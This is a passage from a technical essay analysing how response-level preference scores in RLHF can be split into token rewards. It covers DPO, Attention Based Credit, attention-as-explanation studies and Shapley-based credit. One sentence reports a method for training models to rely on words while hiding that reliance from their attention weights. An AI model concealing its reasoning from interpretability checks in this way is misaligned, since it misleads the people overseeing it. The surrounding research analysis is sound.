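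In the Moon example, response A scored 1.2 and response B scored 0.4. One split of A's score gives the true sentence 1.8 and the false one −0.6. Another gives the true sentence 0.2 and the false one 1.0, which corresponds to $\varphi = -1.6$ at the prefix that ends between them. Both splits give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.69 and have a loss of 0.37, but the second split rewards the false claim about the Earth's shadow five times as much as the correct explanation.

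Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) had already proved a more general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They showed that comparisons of whole trajectories determine a reward function only up to changes of this kind in which $\varphi$ has the same value at every starting state. Their setting differs slightly from text generation because it has finitely many states and discounts future rewards. In RLHF the ambiguity is slightly larger, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt, so $\varphi$ can differ between prompts. Demonstrations wouldn't remove the ambiguity either. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies learning rewards from an expert's behaviour over a fixed number of steps, finds the same ambiguity and also shows that rewards for actions the expert never takes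 are completely undetermined.

Comparisons of fragments are much more informative than comparisons of complete responses to a shared prompt, which are close to the least informative one could choose. Skalse and colleagues show that fragment comparisons determine the reward on every transition that can occur. A fragment can start and stop anywhere, so $\varphi$ at its two ends no longer drops out. Christiano and colleagues showed people fragments, in the form of video clips.

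According to Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity in the reward is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result in the intended application. Here, all the splits give the same total, so the ambiguity doesn't affect ranking finished responses or, at least for a plain sum, finding the policy with the highest expected total. It does affect highlighting the false sentence for a reader, because that depends on how the total is split.

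### Trading weight against reward

Attention weights add another degree of freedom. The score is now $\sum_t w_t r_t$, so dividing a token's weight by three and tripling its reward leaves its contribution unchanged.

Two constraints of the Preference Transformer might seem to block this trade. The weights must add up to one, and the reward at token $t$ may depend only on the prefix. But the last token can absorb the difference. Choose a factor $g \geq 1$ for every incomplete prefix, and for every token before the last set

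$$r'_t = g(s_{t+1})\,r_t, \qquad w'_t = \frac{w_t}{g(s_{t+1})}.$$

The earlier weights add up to less than before (or the same, if every $g$ is 1). The last token gets the remaining weight, $w'_T = 1 - \sum_{t<T} w'_t$, and the reward $r'_T = w_T r_T / w'_T$. This is allowed because the last token's reward may depend on the complete response. The score is unchanged.

The table shows three splits of response A, using sentences instead of tokens. Response B has a single sentence with weight 1 and reward 0.4, so all three splits give a loss of 0.37.

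| Split | True sentence (weight × reward) | False sentence (weight × reward) | Score | Unweighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 × 2.0 | 0.25 × (−1.2) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Weight traded for reward | 0.25 × 6.0 | 0.75 × (−0.4) | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| Credit moved as well | 0.50 × 0.4 | 0.50 × 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The first two splits put the most attention on different sentences, although the contributions are identical. In the third, the false sentence is now ranked as the better one.

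Kim and colleagues train their policy on the unweighted rewards, whose totals are in the last column. If the preference model used a plain sum of token rewards, the ambiguity couldn't affect the best policy. With attention weights, the same response has an unweighted total of 0.8, 5.6 or 2.4 depending on a choice that the loss doesn't constrain, so two models that predict preferences equally well can lead to different policies.

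### The last-token scorer as a special case

Let $f(x,y)$ be the score from any response-level reward model. Choose any positive weights and any rewards for the tokens before the last, and set

$$r_T = \frac{1}{w_T}\Big(f(x,y) - \sum_{t<T} w_t r_t\Big).$$

The weighted sum can equal the response's score $f(x,y)$ exactly even if every token except the last has zero reward. The last position can compute the reward this requires because its hidden state covers the whole response. In the simplest case, all tokens have equal weight. Each token in a 50-token response then has a weight of 1/50, so a score of 1.2 requires a reward of 60 on the last token.

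The sentence-level model of Qiu and colleagues works the same way, since its last prefix score has a positive coefficient and adjusting that score can produce any total. A model with bounded token rewards, such as that of Yang and colleagues, which keeps them between 0 and 1, is an exception.

Conversely, a weighted sum is a function of the prompt and the response, so a large enough response-level model can output it directly. The two designs can therefore express the same preference probabilities. If an attention-weighted model predicts held-out preferences better, the gain must come from inductive bias (which functions the network finds easily), optimisation or regularisation. Optimisation is a plausible source, because the weighted sum sends gradient directly to every position instead of only through the last hidden state. The attention layer's extra parameters might also help. Higher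 accuracy by itself is not evidence that the token rewards are correct.

### What shared parameters can recover

The strongest objection to these conclusions is that the proofs let each token reward vary independently, while a real network computes all of them with the same parameters. The same words and claims recur across thousands of preference pairs, and a division of reward among tokens should be easier to learn if it treats them consistently.

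The reply works if a sentence has roughly the same reward wherever it appears. Suppose many annotators compare the true Moon sentence alone with response B, and it wins 80% of the time. With the false sentence added, it wins 69% of the time. These rates correspond to score differences of 1.4 and 0.8. If the true sentence contributes the same amount in both cases, the false one must have a reward of −0.6. Giving the false sentence +1.0 would mean that the true sentence is worth 1.8 alone but 0.2 alongside the false one, which would contradict the assumption that its reward is roughly constant. Estimating sentence rewards this way is ordinary logistic regression, with the sentences of a response as its features.

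Learning token rewards from response-level preferences can fail in the same ways as regression. For example, if a true sentence and a false one always appear together, the data determine only the sum of their rewards.

Spurious correlations are worse because they produce a confident wrong estimate. Suppose correct responses deserve one point more than incorrect ones and headings deserve nothing. Suppose also that 80% of correct responses have a heading, against 20% of incorrect ones, perhaps because the stronger of two models uses headings more often. If half of all responses are correct and the network can detect headings but not correctness, the best fit gives a heading a reward of about 0.57. More data of the same kind makes that estimate more precise without moving it towards zero. Fixing this requires either enough correct responses without headings and incorrect ones with them to break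 the correlation, or a network good enough to recognise correctness.

A transformer can also give the same sentence different rewards in different contexts. The hidden state at a full stop can summarise the whole sentence, and the one at the end can summarise the whole response, so the network may learn most easily to put the reward at those tokens. That could be why Qiu and colleagues found the largest weighted rewards at sentence boundaries.

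Sharing parameters doesn't give meaning to outputs that the loss leaves out. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* tests seven standard response-level models by reading their scores halfway through each response. Depending on the model, the preferred response had the higher score at that point in only 48 to 60% of pairs. Half a response isn't enough for perfect accuracy, but the models used the same head and nearly the same parameters there as at the end, where they were 84 to 94% accurate.

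### Rules that single out one split

The alternative is to impose a rule that the token rewards must satisfy at every prefix. Given the scores of all complete responses, each rule in the table below determines a single split. Each rule fixes the value of a prefix once the values of all its continuations are known, so every value can be calculated by working backwards from the ends of the responses. The last column applies each rule to the token "12" in the arithmetic example, assuming that the reference model generates text like that in the training data.

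| Rule at every prefix | What the token reward becomes | Reward of "12" |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens but the last have reward 0 | A response-level score | 0 |
| The possible next tokens have an average reward of 0, weighted by how often the training authors write them | Change in expected final score | −1.12 |
| The best next token has reward 0 | Optimal advantage | −0.50 |
| $\exp(r/\beta)$ averages 1 over the reference model's next tokens | DPO's log-ratio | −1.18 at $\beta = 1$, −0.71 at $\beta = 0.1$ |

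All of these predict exactly the same preferences. An attention-weighted reward model follows none of them.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, a method that weights the tokens in DPO by their estimated importance, spell out the proof for advantages. The definition of the advantage gives $r_t = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + V^\pi(s_t) - V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. Summing over a response, the intermediate values cancel, the value after the last token is zero, and what remains is

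$$\sum_t r_t = V^\pi(x) + \sum_t A^\pi(s_t, a_t).$$

Both responses share the prompt, so $V^\pi(x)$ drops out of the comparison and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t A^\pi(s_t^1,a_t^1) - \sum_t A^\pi(s_t^2,a_t^2)\Big).$$

The identity holds for every policy $\pi$, so training token rewards on preferences does not establish that they are advantages. A model trained with this loss could equally be estimating the advantages of the reference model, of an ideal writer, or of no particular policy.

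### Regret-based preferences

Researchers have also tried to settle the matter by asking how people actually judge. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards in what they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume instead that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. They measure this by regret. For a segment $\tau$ that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$, with no randomness in the transitions,

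$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the value under optimal behaviour. Regret equals minus the sum of the optimal advantages along the way. In one of their examples, every step costs 1 and two clips each last two steps, so both have a total reward of −2. One clip shows optimal behaviour and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first, which a sum of rewards can't explain.

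*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model and found that it described human choices better than the sum-based model. It also proved that, given unlimited and exhaustive data, regret-based preferences identify the set of optimal policies, while sum-based preferences don't always. Knox and colleagues argue that if people do judge by regret, the standard loss has been learning optimal advantages, which developers have mistaken for rewards. They find the mistake fairly harmless as long as the best action in every state has a learned value of zero. This condition is the third rule in the table, and the learned function doesn't satisfy it automatically.

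This evidence comes from clips and doesn't carry over to complete responses. The start value $V^*(s_0)$ cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, and $V^*(s_n)$ is zero because nothing follows a finished response. The regret model then predicts the same choices between complete responses as the sum of rewards does, as Knox and colleagues point out and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) repeats.

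Conversations are a partial exception. If the user will reply, the episode continues after the response ends, and an annotator may like a clarifying question because of the conversation it leads to. Regret can account for this, unlike the sum of rewards so far, but it would only help determine the value of whole turns, not of the tokens inside them.

### DPO's implicit token rewards

Rafailov and colleagues worked out what DPO's token reward, the scaled log-ratio of policy to reference probability, means once the policy is optimal:

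$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Here $V^*$ is the value under the KL-penalised objective. The right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage in that setting, and it has the same form as the change by $\varphi$ above, with $V^*$ in place of $\varphi$. The trained language model's logits, its scores for each possible next token before the softmax, can be read as a Q-function, which gives the total future reward expected after each choice.

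Under that reading, the policy does not uniquely determine the Q-values or the rewards they imply, because adding a constant to all the logits at a prefix changes both but leaves the policy the same. The log-ratios cannot be shifted in this way, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one at every prefix. The last rule in the table follows from this constraint. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can still reproduce the preferences implied by any token rewards.

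So DPO does determine a single split across tokens, but that split depends partly on the reference model and on $\beta$. If the reference model in the arithmetic example corrected itself nine times in ten instead of one time in ten, the log-ratio for "12" at $\beta = 1$ would go from −1.18 to about −0.47, even though every response kept the same score. The guarantee also requires the policy to be optimal over all possible responses. Real training data contain only a few responses per prompt, so the policy has to generalise to the rest.

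There is little evidence so far that this yields useful credit. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level position" to "management position". The log-ratios dropped at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere, and the second error still stood out after the first. But these were deliberate, blatant errors in a handful of examples, and the researchers call for a larger study.

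### Bringing in other information

Some methods take the missing information from another source. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, observe that DPO's token rewards "often lack direct guidance" and use a language model to supply it. They prompt the model to rewrite a response, once to make it better and once to make it worse, and compute the probability of each original token under both instructions. The token's reward is the logistic function of the log-ratio of the two probabilities, minus 0.5. A token with probability 0.6 under the "better" instruction and 0.2 under the "worse" one gets +0.25. An extra term in the DPO loss then raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The term favours one split of the reward over others with the same totals, but the meaning of that split depends on which tokens the language model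 makes more probable under the "better" instruction than under the "worse" one.

Liu and colleagues also compare two models, one that favours good tokens and one that favours bad ones. In one version, they fine-tune the first on winning responses and the second on losing responses. If both models fit their data perfectly, then by Bayes' rule the log-ratio of their probabilities for a token equals the change in the log-odds that the response will win. This is an expected-outcome reward learned from preference data alone. The pairs therefore contain information about prefixes, namely how often responses that begin a certain way win, but the Bradley-Terry loss on totals doesn't use it.

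Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, criticise such methods for only redistributing a response-level signal. They instead assume a Bradley-Terry model for single tokens, in which the winner's next token beats the loser's next token at each position, given the two prefixes. Because the prefixes differ, their values no longer cancel, and a small extra network has to estimate the correction. They prove that, under this assumption, their loss recovers a policy that is optimal at every prefix. The assumption seems hard to defend for cases like the Moon response, where the tokens of the false sentence would count as winners because they are in the response that won.

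### Training prefix scores to predict the final score

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* takes a more direct route. Its method, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the standard architecture and preference data but trains the output at every token to equal the expected final score. Write $S_k$ for the output after token $k$ and $S_K$ for the final score. Two terms join the Bradley-Terry loss for each response:

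$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\big(S_k - [S_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k \le K}\big(S_{k-1} - [S_k]\big)^2.$$

Training treats the value in square brackets as a constant, so the earlier output moves towards the later one and not the reverse.

The lookahead term trains each output to predict the average final score of responses that continue from the same prefix, because the mean minimizes the expected squared error. The smoothness term reaches the same average step by step. It trains the last output before the end to predict the final score, the output before that to predict the one after it, and so on back to the start. Without the brackets, each output would settle halfway between the previous output and the expected next one. The two terms correspond to the two standard ways to train a value function, from complete outcomes or from the next prediction.

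A token's reward is then the increment $S_k - S_{k-1}$, and the increments add up to the final score if the empty response scores zero. This is the expected-score rule from the table, and in the arithmetic example it would give "12" a reward of −1.12. The reward measures the change in expected score, not the token's own quality. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", one of the trained models lowers its score over the first words of "It is Rome" and raises it sharply at "Rome". The words "It is" are not a mistake, but responses that start this way tend to end with a slightly lower score than a bare "Rome". In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score falls steeply at the mistake and partly recovers because the later numbers are correct.

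The theory assumes many continuations of each prefix, but in real data almost every prefix longer than a few words occurs once. A model that memorised its training set could reduce the lookahead term to zero by outputting the final score from the first token, which would then receive all the credit. Training for a single epoch, as in the paper, makes this less likely. The extra terms also need small coefficients. With the lookahead term alone on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a coefficient of 0.01 left accuracy on complete responses at about 93%, but a coefficient of 1 cut it to 73%.

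The paper tests how well the model's outputs match true expectations. From the early tokens, the model underestimates responses that annotators preferred and overestimates those they rejected. A perfect forecast would show the same pattern once the responses are sorted by outcome, so this is not a flaw. The positive correlation between the remaining error and the current score is more telling. Prefixes with high scores tend to end even higher than predicted, so the forecasts are not extreme enough. The score also often jumps sharply at the end-of-response marker. Part of this jump is legitimate, since the response could still have added an error or a correction until then, but the last token still receives much of the credit.

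The expectation also depends on who wrote the training responses, so a different author changes the right answer, as in the earlier example where the same "12" had values of −1.12 and −0.3. In practice, changing the data seems to reduce accuracy only moderately. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a model trained on other data was 8 percentage points less accurate halfway through a response than one trained on that set, and 10 points less accurate at the end.

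## Whether a reward model's attention shows which tokens earned the score

Most of the methods so far train something new to obtain token rewards, such as a weighted sum, a set of prefix scores or a second model. Another approach trains nothing new and instead uses the attention weights of a finished response-level reward model. If the final token attends strongly to a word while the model computes the score, that word may have contributed much of the score.

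### Paying each token its share of attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a method called Attention Based Credit. The policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the reward model reads both and outputs the score $r(x,y)$. On the way to that score, every head in the model's last layer computes an attention weight from the final token to each token of the prompt and the response. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the heads, drop the prompt tokens, and rescale the rest so that they add up to one. With $\alpha_t$ as the resulting share of token $t$, the token's reward is

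$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + \begin{cases} (1-\beta)\, r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The mixing parameter $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the last token receives the whole score, as in ordinary RLHF, and at 1 the attention weights alone determine how the score is split among the tokens. The token rewards add up to $r(x,y)$ for any $\beta$, and the usual KL penalty is applied in addition.

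Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Italy?" and a reward model gives the response "It is Rome." a score of 1.2. The final token puts 60% of its attention on the prompt and 40% on the four tokens of the response.

| Token | Raw attention | Share $\alpha_t$ | Reward at $\beta = 1$ | Reward at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
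| Rome | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| . | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The shares depend on the complete response, so the method can assign token rewards only after the policy has finished generating it. This works with PPO, which collects whole responses before it updates. The reward model and the policy need the same tokeniser, or their tokens won't match. Chan and colleagues argue that this redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Even if that is right, it wouldn't show that the shares are correct, because equal shares would add up to the same total.

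### Weights that the loss never fitted as shares

These weights differ from those in the Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues, although both come from a softmax. In the Preference Transformer, the preference loss trains the weights and the token rewards together, and each product $w_t r_t$ is a term in the score.

In Attention Based Credit, the equation $\sum_t \alpha_t\, r(x,y) = r(x,y)$ holds for any weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to one, including random ones. The reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is therefore no evidence that its attention divides the score correctly among the tokens.

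The attention weights did help to produce the score, but they multiplied vectors. Take a last layer with one head and leave out the feed-forward network and the normalisation that a real transformer applies afterwards. The layer adds the attended values to the final token's vector $h_T$, and the scalar head $w$ reads the result:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T + \sum_j \alpha_j\, c_j, \qquad c_j = w^\top W_O\, v_j.$$

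Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$, $W_O$ is the layer's output matrix, $\alpha_j$ is the raw attention weight, and $j$ runs over the prompt and the response. Position $j$ contributes $\alpha_j c_j$ in this layer. The factor $c_j$ can be large, zero or negative, but Attention Based Credit replaces it with the same number for every token.

In the Rome example, suppose $c_j$ is 0.5 at "Rome", 5 at the full stop and zero everywhere else. "Rome" then contributes $0.24 \times 0.5 = 0.12$ and the full stop $0.12 \times 5 = 0.60$. The remaining 0.48 of the score was already in $h_T$ before the last layer, so that layer's attention weights don't account for it. Attention Based Credit at $\beta = 1$ assigns 0.72 to "Rome" and 0.36 to the full stop, which reverses their order.

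A trained model need not look like this. In practice, tokens with large attention weights may also make large contributions, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Its main models were bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. The layer gives each position a weight, and the model predicts from the weighted average of the LSTM's vectors at those positions. If the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

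For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text three times: by attention, by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and by the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the fraction of word pairs in the same order minus the fraction in the opposite order. On film reviews, the average $\tau$ was about 0.30 between attention and deletion and 0.37 between attention and gradients. A $\tau$ of 0.30 means the two rankings order 65% of pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%. Across all the datasets, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about sport to 0.47 on hospital discharge summaries. The deletion and gradient rankings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the attention ranking.

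The second test was whether different attention weights could give the same prediction. In one film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and predicted with near certainty that the review was negative. Jain and Wallace found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

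Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's first test but reject the second, which detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. No trained model had produced those alternatives. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so many weightings are bound to produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one possible.

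The simplest check Wiegreffe and Pinter propose is to make all the attention weights equal and retrain the model. On two news datasets, this lowered F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by less than 0.01. The model hardly needed attention for those datasets, and Wiegreffe and Pinter remark that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For predicting diabetes from discharge summaries, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points. Across these runs, the attention weights stayed much the same on short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes.

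In their check most relevant to token rewards, they train a simple network that processes each word without access to the neighbouring words, and combine its outputs using weights from another source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
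| Attention of the trained LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Attention of an LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention did better than equal weights on all four datasets, so it isn't arbitrary. The last row uses attention from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make similar predictions with different attention. Those weights were much less useful than the LSTM's, except on anaemia, where they did just as well.

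This is close to how Attention Based Credit uses attention, since weights from one network guide the training of another. Weights that tend to be higher on relevant words could speed up learning even if they poorly explain how the reward model reached a particular score. But the simple network learns whether each word counts for or against a label, while Attention Based Credit multiplies every weight by the same score, so a relevant mistake still gets credit.

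Later work adds to the doubts about faithfulness. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which reviews the dispute, describes a study by Serrano and Smith, who modified attention weights directly and found that the largest often don't mark the representations that matter most to the prediction. It also describes a method for training models to put little attention on chosen words while demonstrably relying on them. Normal reward model training doesn't encourage such concealment, but the method shows that a model can predict well even when its attention weights are misleading. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu considered only tasks where attention agrees well with measured importance, and still concluded from human studies that it doesn't work as an explanation that increases trust. That counts against using attention to highlight a response for a reader,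 but has little bearing on its use as a training signal.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Most of this evidence comes from LSTMs with one attention layer, as the 2020 review points out. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, depending on the dataset. Attention tracked importance much better when each vector contained information about only one word. This suggests that attention would track importance less well in a transformer, where each vector also contains information about other words.

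In the last layer of a transformer, the vector at each position contains information from many words, because earlier layers have mixed them. Suppose the last layer puts 60% of its attention on the full stop of "It is Rome." and the full stop's vector drew 70% of its content from "Rome" one layer down. Then 42% of the final attention leads back to "Rome" by that route, but Attention Based Credit assigns all 60% to the full stop. Sentence boundaries, where Qiu and colleagues found the largest weighted rewards, are likely places for this to happen. One can trace attention back by multiplying the weights of successive layers, but the product still leaves out what the value vectors contain and how the scalar head uses them.

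Information can also reach the final token in an earlier layer and stay there, which the term $w^\top h_T$ in the equation above represents. If most of the evidence for the score arrives this way, the last layer's attention mostly doesn't show which tokens it came from.

Attention sinks are a further complication. A head's softmax weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. In that case, trained transformers often put most of the weight on a token with little content, usually the first in the text. Its value vector tends to be small, so the weight has little effect on the output. Attention Based Credit removes the most common sink by dropping the prompt, which contains the first token.

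Averaging over heads before rescaling helps here too. Suppose one head puts 96% of its attention on the first token of the prompt and 1% on each of four response tokens, while another puts 20% on the prompt and 10%, 10%, 50% and 10% on the response tokens. Averaging first gives the third response token a share of 0.61. Rescaling each head first would give it only 0.44, because the head that puts little attention on the response would count as much as the other. But sinks can also form on punctuation and other separators in the response, and dropping the prompt doesn't remove those.

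It is also unclear which layer and heads to use. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 sets of weights from its final token. Chan and colleagues use the last layer because they consider it the most relevant to the prediction, and they suggest examining individual heads if some turn out to specialise. A plain average over attention heads gives equal influence to a head that the score depends on and one whose output the scalar head ignores.

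Jain and Wallace's deletion test would work almost unchanged on a reward model. One would delete or mask each token of a response, record how much the score drops, and compare the ranking of tokens by drop with their attention shares. Work on attention as a source of rewards has mostly measured the trained policy instead, which does not separate the quality of the shares from the benefit of giving rewards earlier.

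### One sign for every token

Attention weights can't be negative, so all token rewards in a response have the same sign as its score. In the Moon example, suppose the true sentence contributes +1.8 and the false one about the Earth's shadow −0.6, for a score of 1.2. If the reward model's attention is 60% on the true sentence and 40% on the false one, Attention Based Credit at $\beta = 1$ gives them rewards of +0.72 and +0.48. The false sentence gets a positive reward even though it lowered the score, and no other attention weights could make that reward negative.

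Attention weighting can give an error more reward when the reward model is better at detecting errors. Suppose the model detects the false sentence and puts 70% of its attention there. That sentence then receives +0.84, while the true one receives +0.36.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad parts of a response are treated the same if both attract attention. They argue that this does limited damage because a response with both will score near zero, which keeps its token rewards near zero too. That depends on the zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix. Subtracting 2 from every score turns the 1.2 into −0.8. The true sentence, with 60% of the attention, then receives −0.48, a larger penalty than the −0.32 for the other sentence, which has 40%. Normalising the scores to an average of zero makes the choice of zero point less arbitrary, but a response somewhat above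 average still earns a positive reward for each of its errors.

In PPO, an accurate value model could still give the false sentence a negative advantage, but the reason for wanting token rewards was that such a model is hard to train.

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues mention attribution methods such as DeepLIFT, which separate positive from negative contributions. These methods would require far more computation than reading the attention weights.

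### Misallocated attention in reward models

Even as a rough guide to relevance, attention can go wrong together with the score. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, trained a response-level reward model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Zang then divided each test sequence, prompt and response together, into ten equal stages and measured how much attention had accumulated by the end of each one. In sequences that the model judged correctly, the total grew steadily. In misjudged ones it jumped in the late stages. Zang calls this attention hacking. (The term doesn't involve an attacker. It means that misplaced attention distorts the score.)

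Attention Based Credit would then reward the last part of a response most heavily in the cases where the score is wrong. But the pattern is a correlation, and the misjudged sequences may have been harder in some way that also affects attention.

Zang also masked the sequences from the front and found that accuracy stayed stable at first, then fell sharply once 80% of each sequence was masked. Zang attributes this to causal attention stopping the model from interacting with earlier tokens, but a causal mask hides later tokens. A simpler possible cause is that each sequence starts with the prompt, which both responses share, so masking it removes nothing that directly distinguishes them. The late drop would then partly reflect where the responses are in the sequence.

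The second cause Zang identifies is that a reward model processes the two responses separately, so it can't compare them token by token. The evidence is one customer-service exchange, in which a model that gave the right judgment separated conflicting words such as "expedited" and "wait", while a model that gave the wrong judgment did not.

The proposed fix, interaction distillation, trains the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller teacher. The teacher is DeBERTa, a transformer without a causal mask, fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence follows from another. It takes the chosen and rejected responses as a single input, so its attention covers both. During training, the reward model's queries and keys produce a corresponding attention map across the pair, and an extra loss term penalises the distance between the two maps. This adds about 5% to the training time but doesn't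 slow the model in use.

The new reward model averaged 68.1% accuracy on two benchmarks of preference pairs, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary reward model. Zang also trained a policy with PPO on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare their responses. Excluding ties, which made up 39% of the helpfulness comparisons, the policy trained on the new model won 61% of comparisons on helpfulness, 66% on harmlessness and 62% on summarisation. Removing the loss term for attention within each response hurt performance more than removing the one for attention between responses.

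Constraining attention can make a reward model better, but it doesn't follow that the constrained attention shows which tokens earned the score. Zang changed the queries and keys that produce the score and never tested whether each token's attention weight matches its share of the score.

### Attention from a model of what happens next

*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) takes attention from a model unrelated to rewards. Its method, Hindsight PRIOR, is for simulated robots. It learns a reward for every step from preferences between segments of behaviour, and adds up the step rewards to score each segment. Many reward functions fit the same preferences, and the method uses attention to choose among them.

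The attention comes from a world model, a transformer trained to predict the robot's next state from the states and actions before it. Verma and Metcalf average its attention over all layers and use the result, $\alpha_t$, as the importance of step $t$. They assume that the steps which best predict what follows also summarise the behaviour, and that people base their judgements on those steps. The current reward function gives the segment a total $\hat G$, and an extra squared-error term moves each step's reward towards $\alpha_t \hat G$. The preference loss still applies, so the attention influences how the total is split across steps but doesn't fix each step's reward.

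Suppose a segment's three steps have rewards 0.2, 1.0 and −0.4, which add up to 0.8, and importances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The targets are then 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. The third target is positive although the step's current reward is negative, so the sign problem returns in a milder form. The extra term discourages negative rewards in a segment with a positive total but doesn't forbid them.

Hindsight PRIOR reached a success rate of at least 80% on robot-arm tasks with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods needed. Its policies also collected 20% more reward on average on those tasks and 15% more on movement tasks. Because the target was a hand-written reward function for each task, this is a cleaner test of reward learning than most text experiments.

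The idea is harder to justify for language. The obvious choice of world model for text is a language model, and the tokens that help to predict the next word aren't necessarily the ones that make an answer good. In "The Moon has phases because of the Earth's shadow", the word "Moon" helps to predict much of what follows, but the mistake is in "shadow". Chan and colleagues try something similar in a variant of their method that takes the shares from the policy's own attention.

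### Masking tokens and measuring the change

Removing a token and scoring the response again is a more direct way to measure what that token contributed. For a 50-token response, this takes 50 extra passes through the reward model, and it fails when tokens repeat the same information. If a response states the right answer twice, both statements would receive zero credit, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

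Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by considering every subset of tokens. Let $f(S)$ be the score when only the tokens in $S$ are visible and $n$ the number of tokens. The credit of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all tokens. This equals the token's average effect when the tokens appear one at a time in random order. If the repeated answer is worth 1 point however often it appears, each of the two statements comes first half the time and receives 0.5. The credits add up to the difference between the full score and the score with everything masked, and they can be negative. But 50 tokens have about $10^{15}$ subsets, so any practical method has to sample. It must also trust the reward model's scores for texts full of holes, which the model rarely or never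 saw in training.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two such methods, SHAP and LIME. Both mask different combinations of tokens, score the results and fit a linear function with one coefficient per token. SHAP weights the combinations so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, while LIME gives more weight to texts close to the original.

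Koo and colleagues then pass the coefficients through a softmax and multiply the resulting shares by the response's score, which discards the coefficients' signs. Suppose the Moon response's coefficients are +1.8 for the true sentence and −0.6 for the false one. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.92 and 0.08, and a score of 1.2 gives rewards of +1.10 and +0.10, which are at least in the right order. But if a response has coefficients of +0.3 and −1.5 and a score of −1.2, the shares are 0.86 and 0.14 and the rewards are −1.03 and −0.17, so the good sentence takes most of the penalty. Using the coefficients directly as rewards would avoid this.

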